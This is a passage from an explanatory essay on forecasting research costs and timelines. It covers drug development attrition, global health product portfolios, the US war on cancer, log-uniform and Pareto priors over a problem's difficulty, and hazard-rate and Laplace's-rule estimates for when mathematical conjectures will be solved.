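The best-known application is by DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*. Love (2016), in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, works through their figures for human trials, in 2013 dollars:

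| Phase | Cost per candidate | Chance of approval | Candidates per approval | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.3 million | 11.8% | 8.5 | $213.9 million |
| 2 | $58.6 million | 19.9% | 5.0 | $295.0 million |
| 3 | $255.4 million | 55.9% | 1.8 | $456.5 million |

Taking one drug through all three phases of human trials costs $339 million, but the expected cost per approval is $965 million because nearly two-thirds of the money goes to candidates that fail. DiMasi and colleagues add $430 million for work before the trials, for a total of $1,395 million.

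DiMasi and colleagues then add the cost of capital, the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. At a yearly rate r, a dollar spent t years before approval counts as (1 + r)ᵗ dollars. They use a rate of 10.5 percent above inflation, so a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. This raises the trial costs from $965 million to $1,460 million, which is about what the formula gives if companies spend the money for the three phases 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5 years before approval. The cost of the earlier work rises proportionally more, from $430 million to $1,098 million, because companies pay for it first. The total is $2,558 million. A company deciding whether to invest needs that figure, but a government deciding how much cash to set aside should use the total before the cost of capital, $1,395 million.

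Both figures are averages over many drugs, so they can mislead a funder who needs one particular drug. If 8.5 candidates enter phase 1 for each approval on average, a funder who starts nine has only a 68 percent chance of at least one approval, even if the candidates succeed or fail independently. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes 19 candidates, and testing them all at once would cost about $2.2 billion, more than twice the average cost of an approval.

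### Why estimates of drug costs differ

*R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) reviews published estimates that range from $944 million to $2,826 million per drug in 2019 prices. Three of the main estimates use very different data. The table gives the average from each in 2018 dollars, including the cost of failures and the cost of capital.

| Estimate | Source of costs | Average per approved drug |
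|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | Confidential survey of 10 companies | $2.8 billion |
| Wouters and colleagues | Public accounts of 47 companies | $1.56 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Contracts for clinical trials | $0.88 billion |

DiMasi and colleagues asked ten large and medium-sized companies about 106 randomly chosen compounds. Outsiders cannot check the answers, and drug companies partly fund the Tufts University research centre where DiMasi works. The 11.8 percent success rate came from a larger group of 1,442 compounds that companies first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. By the end of 2013, regulators had approved 103, companies had abandoned 1,157, and 182 were still in progress. The rate is partly a forecast, because it implies that roughly 70 of those 182 would eventually succeed.

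*Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) used the accounts that companies file with the US financial regulator. These gave usable figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018, mostly from smaller companies, which may run cheaper trials. Wouters and colleagues also recorded much less spending before human trials than DiMasi and colleagues did. When they assumed that this early work took the same share of the total as in DiMasi's study, their average rose from $1.56 billion to $2.6 billion. That assumption alone could account for most of the gap between the two studies, and it is poorly supported because, as Love points out, DiMasi and colleagues had no project-level data on early costs and inferred them from companies' overall spending.

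*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the cost per patient by the number of patients and trials, and estimates that phase 3 costs $89 million per drug. That is about a third of the $255 million in the Tufts survey, which Love had already argued was too high. At the industry's own average of $36,500 per patient, $255 million would pay for about 7,000 patients, while most cancer drugs win approval after trials on a few hundred or a few thousand.

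The results are also sensitive to errors in the attrition rates. Wouters and colleagues first reported an average cost of $1.34 billion, then corrected it to $1.56 billion after publishing the notice *Errors in source data for study of drug development costs* (2022). They took their success rates from a table in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), which gave drugs entering phase 2 a 35.1 percent chance of approval. But the same table showed 66.4 percent of drugs passing phase 1 and 13.8 percent reaching approval, which implies that drugs entering phase 2 have about a 21 percent chance, the rate in the corrected paper.

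The average cost of developing a drug can be far from the cost of a typical one. For 38 drugs approved in 2019, *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* gives a mean of $1.31 billion but a median of $708 million. Wouters and colleagues' estimates for individual drugs range from $143 million to $7.4 billion.

None of these studies includes the cost of the research that suggested the drug candidates. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (2025) traces $187 billion of funding from the US National Institutes of Health to 354 of the 356 drugs approved between 2010 and 2019. Most of it paid for basic research on drug targets, the molecules in the body that drugs act on, at an average of $1.3 billion per target. Several drugs can share a target, so adding this average to the cost of each drug would count some of the spending more than once.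 A company can start a pipeline only after someone has found a target, and the model does not estimate how long that will take.

### Why cancer drugs fail more often

Wong and colleagues traced more than 21,000 compounds through trials between 2000 and 2015. Of all programmes that entered phase 1, 13.8 percent reached approval. The rate was 3.4 percent for cancer programmes and 33.4 percent for vaccines against infectious diseases.

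The high failure rate makes cancer drugs expensive to develop, even though each candidate is fairly cheap to test. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that developing one successful cancer drug costs $85 million before counting failures, about half the average for all drugs. Including failures multiplies this by seven, to $596 million, but only triples the cost of the average drug. Adding the cost of capital brings the total for a cancer drug to $1.2 billion. Development takes about 11 years from the start of laboratory testing, compared with just under 10 for the average drug.

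Wong and colleagues calculated the 3.4 percent success rate for cancer by counting each use of a drug separately. If a company tests one drug against ten cancers and it works against one, they record one success and nine failures, even though the company has a product to sell. Counting only each drug's main use raises the success rate for cancer to 11.4 percent. The rate for all uses rose from 1.7 percent in 2012 to 8.3 percent in 2015.

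Cancer drugs are hard to develop partly because patients with the same diagnosis can have tumours with different causes. A drug that works for one patient in ten may look useless in a trial that enrols everyone. Researchers can sometimes use a biomarker, such as a mutation in the tumour, to choose the patients most likely to benefit. *Does biomarker use in oncology improve clinical trial failure risk?* covers 745 drugs for four common cancers and finds that approval was nearly five times as likely where trials used biomarkers. Wong and colleagues found a smaller difference across all diseases, 10.3 percent with biomarkers against 5.5 percent without. The biomarkers may not have caused all of the difference in either study, since companies are more likely to have a biomarker when they already understand how a drug works.

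### Pricing a whole research goal

A funder can apply the same arithmetic to a group of diseases. Terry, Yamey and colleagues (2018), in *Funding global health product R&D*, describe Portfolio-to-Impact, a spreadsheet built for a tropical disease programme at the World Health Organization. It sorts products into 11 types and gives each type a cost, a duration and a success rate for every stage. The figures come from records of more than 25,000 candidates, which the team checked in interviews with over 100 specialists. Applying the expected-cost formula to three of the types gives these results, without the cost of capital:

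| Product | Candidates per launch | Cost per launch | Years for one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drug with a new use, already known to be safe | 3 | $44 million | 4.3 |
| Vaccine made by an established method | 11 | $281 million | 9.5 |
| Vaccine needing a completely new approach | 36 | $937 million | 12.5 |

The novel vaccine costs more than three times as much as the conventional one, mostly because it requires paying for 36 candidates in the laboratory instead of 11. Testing a single novel candidate costs only a quarter more than testing a conventional one.

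The spreadsheet showed that a fund of $100 million a year, starting in 2017, could launch more than ten repurposed drugs by 2030 but would be unlikely to launch anything very innovative. Young and colleagues then adapted it in *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* to cover every candidate in development at the time. Terry and colleagues report that moving 538 candidates through the pipeline would cost about $16.3 billion and produce about 128 products, with a range of 89 to 160. Highly effective vaccines against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria were unlikely to be among them. Such an estimate shows what existing candidates will probably yield, which may not include the products people most want.

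*Health and economic benefits of improving efficiencies in product development* (Center for Policy Impact in Global Health, 2024) lists two malaria vaccines, up from none twenty years earlier. Whether they contradict the 2018 forecast depends on what "highly effective" means. The first, RTS,S, prevented about a third of malaria cases over four years in its main trial. The second, R21, prevented about three-quarters over one year in places where malaria is seasonal.

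In *Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases* (2018), Gouglas, Thanh Le and colleagues asked what it would cost to have at least one promising vaccine for each of 11 diseases, including Ebola, Zika and SARS. They counted a vaccine as promising if it had completed phase 2a, an early test of safety and effect in people. They stopped there because a full trial is almost impossible without an outbreak, so their estimate doesn't include the cost of getting a vaccine licensed for any of the diseases.

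They found 224 candidates in development and collected cost figures from the organisations working on them. Taking one candidate to the end of phase 2a would cost $31 million to $68 million if nothing failed. For a disease with no vaccine yet in human trials, one success would take 11 to 21 laboratory candidates and cost $319 million to $469 million. One success for each of the 11 diseases would cost at least $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion.

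That range looks narrow because Gouglas and colleagues paired low costs with low success rates and high costs with high ones, which partly offset each other. When they paired low costs with high success rates, the total fell to $1.6 billion, and high costs with low success rates raised it to $6.8 billion. They also found that money alone would not be enough for some diseases. SARS had only six candidates, all still in the laboratory, and the model predicted that none would succeed, so researchers would have to invent 5 to 15 more.

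Both models take their success rates from past products, so their estimates can be badly wrong for a disease for which every candidate fails for the same reason. For example, an HIV vaccine planned with average success rates would have looked affordable at any time since the 1980s.

### The war on cancer

In December 1969 campaigners bought full-page newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. They proposed trying to conquer the disease by America's 200th birthday, in 1976. In January 1971 Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. That December he signed the National Cancer Act, which authorised about $1.6 billion over three years but did not promise a cure by any date.

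Lack of funding is a much weaker excuse for cancer research than for fusion, because cancer research received most of the money that advisers to the Senate had recommended. They wanted the yearly cancer budget to reach $800 million to $1 billion by 1976. The budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main federal funder of cancer research, grew from $233 million in 1971 to $762 million in 1976, more than doubling after inflation. By 2024 it was about $7.2 billion, four times the 1971 level in constant dollars. The New York Times put the institute's total spending from 1971 to 2009 at $105 billion.

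The comparison with the bomb and the Moon landing was poor because cancer researchers had no science as settled as the physics behind those projects. In 1971 nobody knew which genetic changes cause human tumours, and researchers did not isolate the first human cancer gene until 1982. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared an all-out effort to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's law of gravity.

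The institute did have one pipeline, because it had been screening chemicals against tumours since the 1950s. Its planners could have estimated the cost of another chemotherapy drug, but they had no record of how many such drugs it takes to cure cancer. A drug can be approved without being a cure. Fojo, Mailankody and Lo (2014), in *Unintended Consequences of Expensive Cancer Therapeutics*, found a median survival gain of 2.1 months among 71 drugs approved for solid tumours between 2002 and 2014. The $1.2 billion that Sertkaya and colleagues estimate for a cancer drug is the cost of getting approval for a drug that may add only a few weeks of life.

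Officials kept setting new goals:

| Set in | Goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Conquer cancer by 1976 | The death rate kept rising until 1991 |
| Mid-1980s | Halve the death rate by 2000 | It fell by about 4 percent from 1980 to 2000 |
| 2003 | Eliminate suffering and death due to cancer by 2015 | Nearly 600,000 Americans died of it in 2015 |
| 2022 | Cut the death rate by at least half in 25 years | Due in 2047 |

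The National Cancer Institute set the goals for 2000 and 2015. Its planners based the 2000 goal on at least a calculation, adding up the gains they expected from less smoking, better diets, more screening and better treatment. Andrew von Eschenbach, the institute's director in 2003, explained that the 2015 goal was to prevent some cancers and turn others into diseases people could live with, not to cure every cancer. Redefining success this way did not make the date any more realistic.

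### Measuring progress

Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, argued that the United States was losing the war against cancer. They found that the death rate from all cancers combined, adjusted for the ageing of the population, had risen between 1950 and 1982. They wrote that 35 years of effort focused mainly on treatment "must be judged a qualified failure", and called for more research on prevention.

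Critics replied that lung cancer, mostly caused by smoking, accounted for the rise, and that death rates from many other cancers had fallen. Treatment had greatly improved for childhood leukaemia, Hodgkin's disease and testicular cancer. Deaths up to 1982 also could not show the full effect of recently adopted treatments. These are fair points about whether the research had achieved anything, but the public goal had been to conquer cancer, and that included lung cancer in smokers. Counting all cancer deaths together also prevents anyone from reporting only the cancers where there has been progress.

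The institute's supporters often pointed instead to the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, which had increased. Screening can raise this figure without saving anyone. Suppose a man has a tumour that will kill him at 70. If doctors find it at 67, he dies within five years of diagnosis. If screening finds it at 63 and treatment makes no difference, he still dies at 70 but counts as a five-year survivor. Prevention can save lives without raising the figure, because people who never get cancer are not counted in it.

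The US cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen 34 percent by 2022, according to *Cancer statistics, 2025* by Siegel and colleagues at the American Cancer Society. Much of the improvement came from outside the search for a cure. In *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts*, Goddard and colleagues (2024) estimate that the United States avoided 5.9 million deaths from five major cancers between 1975 and 2020. They credit prevention and screening with 80 percent of these, and the decline in smoking alone with more than half. Annual cancer deaths still rose, from about 330,000 in 1970 to more than 600,000 in 2022, because the population grew and aged.

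### When one goal becomes many

Researchers learned during the campaign that cancer is a large family of diseases with different causes. The drug imatinib, approved in 2001, blocks the faulty protein that causes chronic myeloid leukaemia, and many patients who take it now live almost as long as other people. It does nothing for most other cancers. Pancreatic cancer still kills most patients within about a year of diagnosis.

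An estimate can be badly wrong if it treats cancer as a single problem when it is many. Suppose cancer consists of 20 separate problems, each with a 90 percent chance of being solved by a given date. If the chances are independent, the probability of solving all 20 by then is only 12 percent, but a planner who thinks of cancer as one problem might put it at 90 percent. If the 20 diseases cause equal numbers of deaths, the expected share of deaths that become preventable is still 90 percent. A goal of curing cancer by that date would therefore probably be missed, but a goal of halving the death rate would almost certainly be met.

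The 2022 target, to halve the cancer death rate in 25 years, is easier to assess than the earlier ones because statisticians already track that rate. Meeting it requires a fall of 2.7 percent a year. *Opportunities for Achieving the Cancer Moonshot Goal of a 50% Reduction in Cancer Mortality by 2047* (Shiels and colleagues, 2023) found that the rate fell by 1.4 percent a year from 2000 to 2015 and by 2.3 percent a year from 2016 to 2019. Halving it would take about 30 years at the faster pace and about 49 at the slower one. Much of the recent improvement came from a fall in lung cancer deaths, so whether the country meets the target will depend partly on how many people quit smoking decades ago.

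## Estimating when even the order of magnitude of the cost is unknown

A pipeline model needs records of many past attempts, and reference class forecasting needs a plan with an estimated cost. Some open problems have neither. If a discovery could plausibly cost $5 billion or $500 billion, the estimator has little evidence except how much people have already spent without finding it.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, introduces a set of models for such cases, which he describes as crude but easy to use and meant as a starting point for rough estimates. In the simplest model, the problem costs a fixed sum, D, to solve, and people gain nothing until total spending reaches D. The estimator doesn't know D, but chooses a lowest plausible value, x, and a highest, y, and gives every doubling between them the same probability. This is a log-uniform prior,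 which Cotton-Barratt calls the box model because its graph on a logarithmic scale is a rectangle.

### How the chance of success grows with spending

On a logarithmic scale, the distance between two sums depends only on their ratio. The whole range has length ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm, and spending z covers ln(z/x) of it. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is the share covered:

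ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose the cost could be anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion. That is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. If the answer is equally likely to fall in any of them, each has a 10 percent chance of containing it. Raising spending from $1 billion to $2 billion therefore adds the same chance of success as raising it from $500 billion to $1 trillion. This pattern, known as logarithmic returns, arises because the estimator doesn't know the cost. In hindsight, the work will have failed for a long time before producing a solution, rather than following a smooth curve.

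Now suppose people have spent $10 billion without success. The probability that was below $10 billion moves to the rest of the range, and the lower bound no longer matters. The chance that the next $10 billion succeeds is

ln(20/10) / ln(1,000/10) = ln 2 / ln 100,

or about 15 percent. For a small extra sum, the chance per unit is 1/(z ln(y/z)), which gives about 2.2 percent for the next billion. Ten further billions give less than 22 percent because the rate falls as total spending grows.

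After the failure, the next doubling has a 15 percent chance of success instead of 10 percent, because fewer doublings remain. But the median total cost has risen from $32 billion to $100 billion.

Much of this depends on the upper bound, which is usually the weakest input. The table holds failed spending at $10 billion and varies only the upper bound.

| Highest plausible difficulty | Chance that the next $10 billion succeeds | Median total cost | Mean total cost |
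|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 30% | $32 billion | $39 billion |
| $1 trillion | 15% | $100 billion | $215 billion |
| $10 trillion | 10% | $316 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| $100 trillion | 8% | $1 trillion | $10.9 trillion |

Raising the upper bound a thousandfold divides the chance of early success by four but multiplies the mean cost by nearly 280. Cotton-Barratt treats the smaller effect on the chance of success as a strength, because a funder comparing problems can be badly wrong about the upper bound and still get a usable answer. The method is much less useful to a finance ministry that wants a total budget, because the mean cost is so sensitive to the bound.

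The sharp edge at y also means that if people had spent $500 billion without success, the model would make success certain within the next $500 billion, even though most observers would probably have become more doubtful. A hard upper bound makes sense only if someone knows a slow method that is sure to work. The genome planners had one, since existing methods would have sequenced the human genome for about $3 billion. An estimator in 1986 could have spread some probability over cheaper methods and put the rest at $3 billion. Conversely, if a problem has a large, predictable component, such as the factories needed to make explosive for the first atomic bomb, the cost of that component sets a minimum, and the flat distribution applies only to the remaining cost.

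### A distribution without an upper bound

Someone who can't defend any upper bound can use a Pareto distribution instead. After spending z without success, the chance that the difficulty exceeds some larger sum w is (z/w)^α, where a larger shape parameter α makes very high costs less likely. The chance of success per extra unit spent is α/z, so α replaces the 1/ln(y/z) in the box model. The chance of success by the time total spending doubles to 2z is 1 − 2^−α.

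| Belief after $10 billion of failed spending | Chance that the next $10 billion succeeds | Median total cost | 90% chance of success by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box model, up to $1 trillion | 15% | $100 billion | $631 billion |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 29% | $40 billion | $1 trillion |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 50% | $20 billion | $100 billion |

When α is 1, the median forecast of the remaining cost always equals the amount already spent, so each further doubling of total spending has a 50 percent chance of solving the problem. The mean cost is infinite for both Pareto rows, so a planner who uses them has to choose a probability of success and budget for that.

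The main argument for the Pareto distribution is that someone with no idea of a problem's scale should hold the same belief about its cost whether they count in dollars or in millions of dollars. Only a power law meets that condition, and it becomes a Pareto distribution once totals below the amount already spent are excluded. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, make this argument and two others, one of which starts from a constant but unknown hazard rate. They applied the distribution to elapsed years instead of money. *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that they wanted to predict when researchers would know how much further progress artificial general intelligence requires, not when they would achieve it. The equivalent for a budget is the amount spent by the time ordinary costing becomes possible.

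None of these arguments determines the value of α. An estimator could try to fit α to the costs of solved problems, but selection bias would make the result too high. The difference between 29 and 50 percent in the table therefore depends on a parameter for which there is little evidence, whereas specialists can at least debate an upper bound.

### Allowing for impossibility

Both distributions assume that enough money will eventually solve the problem. To drop that assumption, the estimator starts with a probability q that a solution exists. Let s be the chance that a solvable problem would have resisted the spending so far. After the failure, the probability that a solution exists is

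qs / (qs + 1 − q).

If the cost range is again $1 billion to $1 trillion, but there is a 20 percent chance at the outset that the problem is impossible, then q is 0.8. A solvable problem had a two-thirds chance of remaining unsolved after the first $10 billion, so s is 0.667. Once that money has been spent without success, the chance that the problem is solvable falls from 80 percent to 73 percent. The chance that the next $10 billion succeeds is then 11 percent, compared with 15 percent if the problem were certain to be solvable.

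| Spent without success | Chance that the problem is impossible | Chance that doubling the total succeeds | Average chance per extra $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 27% | 11% | 1.1% |
| $100 billion | 43% | 17% | 0.17% |
| $500 billion | 71% | 29% | 0.06% |

Spending the first $10 billion without success is only weak evidence that the problem is impossible, because the range of possible costs was so wide that failure was likely anyway. The evidence becomes strong only once spending has covered most of the range. The adjustment also gives the last doubling a 29 percent chance of success, whereas the box model treated success as certain by then. In practice, "impossible" can include any problem that would cost more than the upper bound, because a funder would treat the two in much the same way.

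### What an extra dollar achieves

The benefit of a donation is mostly the time it saves, since other people may solve the problem later without it.

Suppose a field spends $500 million a year and its spending has long grown by 5 percent a year, so it has spent about $10 billion to date. A donor adds $10 million today. If total spending would have reached D in a year when the field spends $1 billion, the donation brings the solution forward by a hundredth of a year, or nearly four days. If a solution is worth $20 billion a year, those days are worth $200 million. If the field is spending $10 billion a year by the time it succeeds, the donation brings the solution forward by only about nine hours, worth $20 million.

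Cotton-Barratt averages over all the possible dates. When spending grows at a steady rate, it takes the same number of years to double each time, so the box model gives each future year the same chance of success. This leads to the formula he applied to fusion. If p is the chance of success by the upper bound, R is current annual spending and B is the annual benefit, the average benefit per extra dollar is approximately

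pB / (R ln(y/z)).

If a solution is certain to exist within the range, this gives about $8.70 for each dollar in the example. The growth rate cancels out because faster growth brings the solution sooner, but each extra dollar then saves less time when the solution arrives.

The formula assumes that other funders don't change their plans. A donation might attract them by showing that the field is worthwhile, or drive them away by making it look well funded. Solving the problem earlier also frees some research money for other uses, but Cotton-Barratt thinks this will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two.

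A funder who pays for the whole problem instead chooses between spending a dollar this year and keeping it for a year to earn interest. If the chance of success per extra dollar is k/z, where z is total spending so far and k is constant, the two options are equally good when z reaches kB/i, where B is the annual benefit of a solution and i is the interest rate. Cotton-Barratt assumes an interest rate of 3 percent and sets k at one fifteenth, which roughly matches an even chance of success before spending has grown a thousandfold. The limit on total spending is then about 2.2 times the annual benefit, so a solution worth $20 billion a year would justify about $44 billion of research before it became better to wait. The problem may still be unsolved when spending reaches that limit.

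### Neglected diseases

Max Dalton, an intern working with Cotton-Barratt, made the first detailed use of the model. He estimated the value of research on diseases that mainly affect poor countries, assuming that extra funding would eliminate each disease sooner. He measured the benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

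For neglected diseases as a whole, the median estimate was 13.9 DALYs saved per $1,000, with a rough 95 percent interval of 1.4 to 130. The charities then recommended by Giving What We Can, a group that advises donors, saved an estimated 20. The results for particular diseases varied enormously:

| Research area | DALYs saved per $1,000 | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 121 | 12 to 1,216 |
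| Salmonella infections | 74 | 1.3 to 4,179 |
| Ascariasis (an intestinal worm) | 63 | 6 to 703 |
| Leprosy | 0.058 | Not given |

Most of the difference comes from how much harm each disease does. Diarrhoeal diseases cause about 89 million DALYs a year and leprosy about 5,500. The difficulty of the research matters less because the formula uses only its logarithm.

Dalton adjusted some inputs for known errors. He assumed that the published costs of successful vaccines understated the true cost by a third, to allow for selection bias. Because training more scientists takes time, he also assumed that a 1 percent increase in funding produces only 0.35 percent more research, though he had no data for that figure.

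A more serious weakness is the assumption that each disease will end because of new research. If cheap existing treatments would eliminate a disease ten years before a vaccine could be ready, bringing the vaccine forward by two years achieves almost nothing, but its benefit in the model is still two years of the disease's global burden. Dalton spent about two weeks on the work and concluded that it justified closer study of particular diseases, but not an immediate change in what donors fund.

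### Partial progress and uneven money

Work on a problem often produces benefits before the problem is completely solved. Unfinished cancer research has produced useful drugs, and a partly successful vaccine still saves lives. An estimate can account for this by treating the goal as a collection of smaller problems, each with its own difficulty and benefit. Cotton-Barratt argues that logarithmic returns then appear in the actual results as well as in the forecast. If difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones, each doubling of spending solves a similar number of additional problems.

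He tested this with 100 imaginary problems of equal value, each 5 percent harder than the one before, and divided the money equally among those still unsolved. Sixteen were solved after 200 units of spending and 58 after 1,000. Between those two points, the benefit of an extra unit fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, whereas strict logarithmic returns would have cut it to a fifth. The rule fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and such a discovery needs its own estimate.

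Money also varies in how much research it buys. The best researchers may already work on the problem, so new funds hire less suitable people, and in fields such as fusion a small budget may never pay for the next machine. An estimator can measure difficulty by the amount of research needed and separately estimate how much research the money buys. On Dalton's assumption, doubling the money produces only about 27 percent more research. If the remaining hundredfold range is measured in research rather than money, that increase gives about a 5 percent chance of success instead of 15. The conversion makes the model more realistic but adds another uncertain number.

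### When the goal is visibly far away

Both distributions assign some probability to success with the next dollar. But fusion engineers know that another $100 will not produce a working power plant, and they may be equally sure about the next few billion dollars. They can exclude the sums they consider too small. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, describes the same adjustment for dates, in which a forecaster rules out the next six years but remains ignorant about later ones.

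In the running example, suppose specialists are certain that the next $10 billion will not be enough. The chance of success from that money falls from 15 percent to zero, but the $20 billion after it has an 18 percent chance. The value of a dollar donated today falls only from about $8.70 to about $5, because it still brings the later solution forward. Evidence that a solution is far off therefore matters greatly to someone who needs it soon, but only moderately to someone who will benefit whenever it comes.

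### Learning the difficulty while working

The box model treats spending as a single stream, although researchers choose which ideas to pursue and learn from their failures. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models that choice. A solver pays a fixed cost to invent each new approach, which may be valid or flawed. Effort on a valid approach eventually solves the problem, sooner if the problem is easy, but effort on a flawed approach never does. A failure may therefore be due to a flawed approach or a hard problem, and the solver can't directly observe which.

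If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to give each approach the same amount of effort and abandon it for good if it fails. If the solver doesn't know, the best policy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75 percent chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. On average, a valid approach succeeds twice as fast on an easy problem as on a hard one. The solver puts 1.06 units of effort into the first approach and the same into the second, then divides a further 0.13 units between them before inventing a third.

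The solver goes back to the first approach because the second failure makes the first failure weaker evidence against it. After the first approach fails, the solver puts the chance that the problem is hard at 60 percent and the chance that the approach is valid at 41 percent. When the second approach fails too, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69 percent. A hard problem would explain slow progress on a valid approach, so the chance that the first approach is valid recovers to 43 percent. New approaches also look less promising, which makes a little more work on the old ones worthwhile. As failures accumulate, the solver gives every approach more effort before inventing another.

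The solver eventually stops inventing approaches if "hard" means impossible, because only a limited number are worth trying. If "hard" means slow to solve, the solver never stops inventing them, even if the problem would not have been worth starting had the solver known it was hard. After enough work on a set of approaches, the most likely explanation for failure is that all of them are flawed, and the solver learns nothing about the problem's difficulty from working on flawed approaches. The solver's estimate of the difficulty therefore moves back towards its initial value, and a new approach becomes worth inventing again.

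This means that anyone basing an estimate on money already spent should ask how many distinct ideas the money was used to test. In the same example, 2.12 units of failed effort raise the chance that the problem is hard from 50 percent to 57 percent if the solver spends them all on one approach, and to 69 percent if the solver divides them between two. Ten billion dollars spent on one design is therefore weaker evidence about a problem than ten billion spent on many, although the two count equally in the box model.

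The way a funder pays can affect how many approaches are tried. Wu shows that an entrepreneur who bears the cost of inventing approaches but receives only a share of the reward will try fewer than would be best for the entrepreneur and investor together. Success then tends to come later for the same amount of effort.

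## Estimating the date from how long a problem has resisted

When the spending on a problem is unknown, an estimator can use the number of years it has been open instead. For example, nobody knows how much mathematicians have spent on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, but Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859. The estimator then asks how likely a solution is next year, given that the problem is still open.

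That probability is the hazard rate. If it is the same every year, the chance that a problem stays open for t years is

(1 − h)ᵗ,

where h is the hazard rate. Plotting this against t gives a survival curve, which shows the share of problems still open at each age. With a hazard rate of 1 percent, 90 percent of problems are still open after ten years and 37 percent after a century. The half-life, the age at which half of them remain open, is 69 years.

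If the hazard rate is constant, a problem has the same chance of being solved next year whether it has been open for 300 years or a week. This assumption may be reasonable when success depends on someone having the right idea, but not when the work has known steps. The Human Genome Project, for example, had almost no chance of finishing in its first year and a good chance in its thirteenth.

### How long conjectures last

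Mathematical conjectures make good data because someone usually recorded when each was proposed and settled. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study in which the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020.

Many of those conjectures were still open, so their final ages were unknown. Leaving them out would cause selection bias. The group used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which counts each open problem for as long as anyone has observed it. Suppose mathematicians settled three of five conjectures after 20, 50 and 100 years, and the other two are still open at 60 and 150 years. At age 20 one of the five is settled, so the estimated share still open is 80 percent. At 50 one of the remaining four is settled, which lowers the estimate to 60 percent. Only two have been observed to age 100,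 and one is settled then, which halves the estimate to 30 percent. An estimate based only on the three solved conjectures would imply that none lasts more than a century.

The study found a half-life of about 100 years (117 with the best-fitting curve). A half-life of 100 years means a hazard rate of 1 − 2^(−1/100), or 0.7 percent a year. At that rate, a conjecture from 1859, such as the Riemann hypothesis, has a 2^(−1.67), or about 31 percent, chance of still being open after 167 years, so its age is only weak evidence that it is harder than other famous conjectures.

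Bergal warns of several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and they probably remember very recent solutions best. Both would make the hazard rate look too high. But especially hard conjectures may become more famous, which would make the rate look too low.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from another Wikipedia list, 60 solved and 84 open. They settled on a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. The AI Impacts estimate is slower, with a half-life of 100 years and an implied average wait of 144. In both cases, the average is longer than the half-life because a few very long waits pull it up. At 1 percent a year, a conjecture from 1859 had a 19 percent chance of remaining unsolved until 2026.

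They had little confidence in their figure. The number of new conjectures on their list grew by about 2 percent a year, so most were young, and such a list will contain few long waits for a solution whatever the true pattern is. The list also seemed to be missing conjectures that mathematicians solved within a few decades, probably because these never became famous. Three other types of curve fitted the data about as well as a constant hazard rate did.

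Hisano and Sornette also gave a 41 percent chance that someone would settle P versus NP, a central question in computer science, by 2024. At a rate of 1 percent a year, a question posed in 1971 has almost exactly that chance of being answered within 53 years. Their estimate seems to ignore that the question was still open in 2012. Starting from that year, the same rate gives only an 11 percent chance of an answer by 2024.

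### Laplace's rule

An estimator with no such records can use a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that the yearly chance of success is constant but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely at first. After n years of failure, the chance of success next year is

1/(n + 2).

The rule works as if the estimator had already seen one success and one failure before the count began. Each further failure is evidence that the true chance is low, so the estimated chance falls over time even if the problem gets no harder. The chance of a solution within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1), so a problem that has been open for 50 years has about an even chance of being solved in the next 50. For old problems, this formula closely resembles the Pareto belief about cost with α equal to 1.

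Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, set up a test of Laplace's rule with 206 conjectures that were open in November 2022. The rule gave a 90 percent chance that mathematicians would solve 6 to 16 of them within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten. A constant hazard rate of 0.7 percent a year predicts only about 4, 7 and 14. Laplace's rule predicts more because it treats young conjectures as likely to be solved soon. Counting the solutions could show which approach is better, but Sempere's ranges assume that the conjectures are solved independently. One new method that solved many of them at once could push the count far outside the range.

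For a new field, the rule gives absurd results. It implies a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of work and a 91 percent chance within ten years. AI research began in 1956, so the rule would have implied a 91 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1966.

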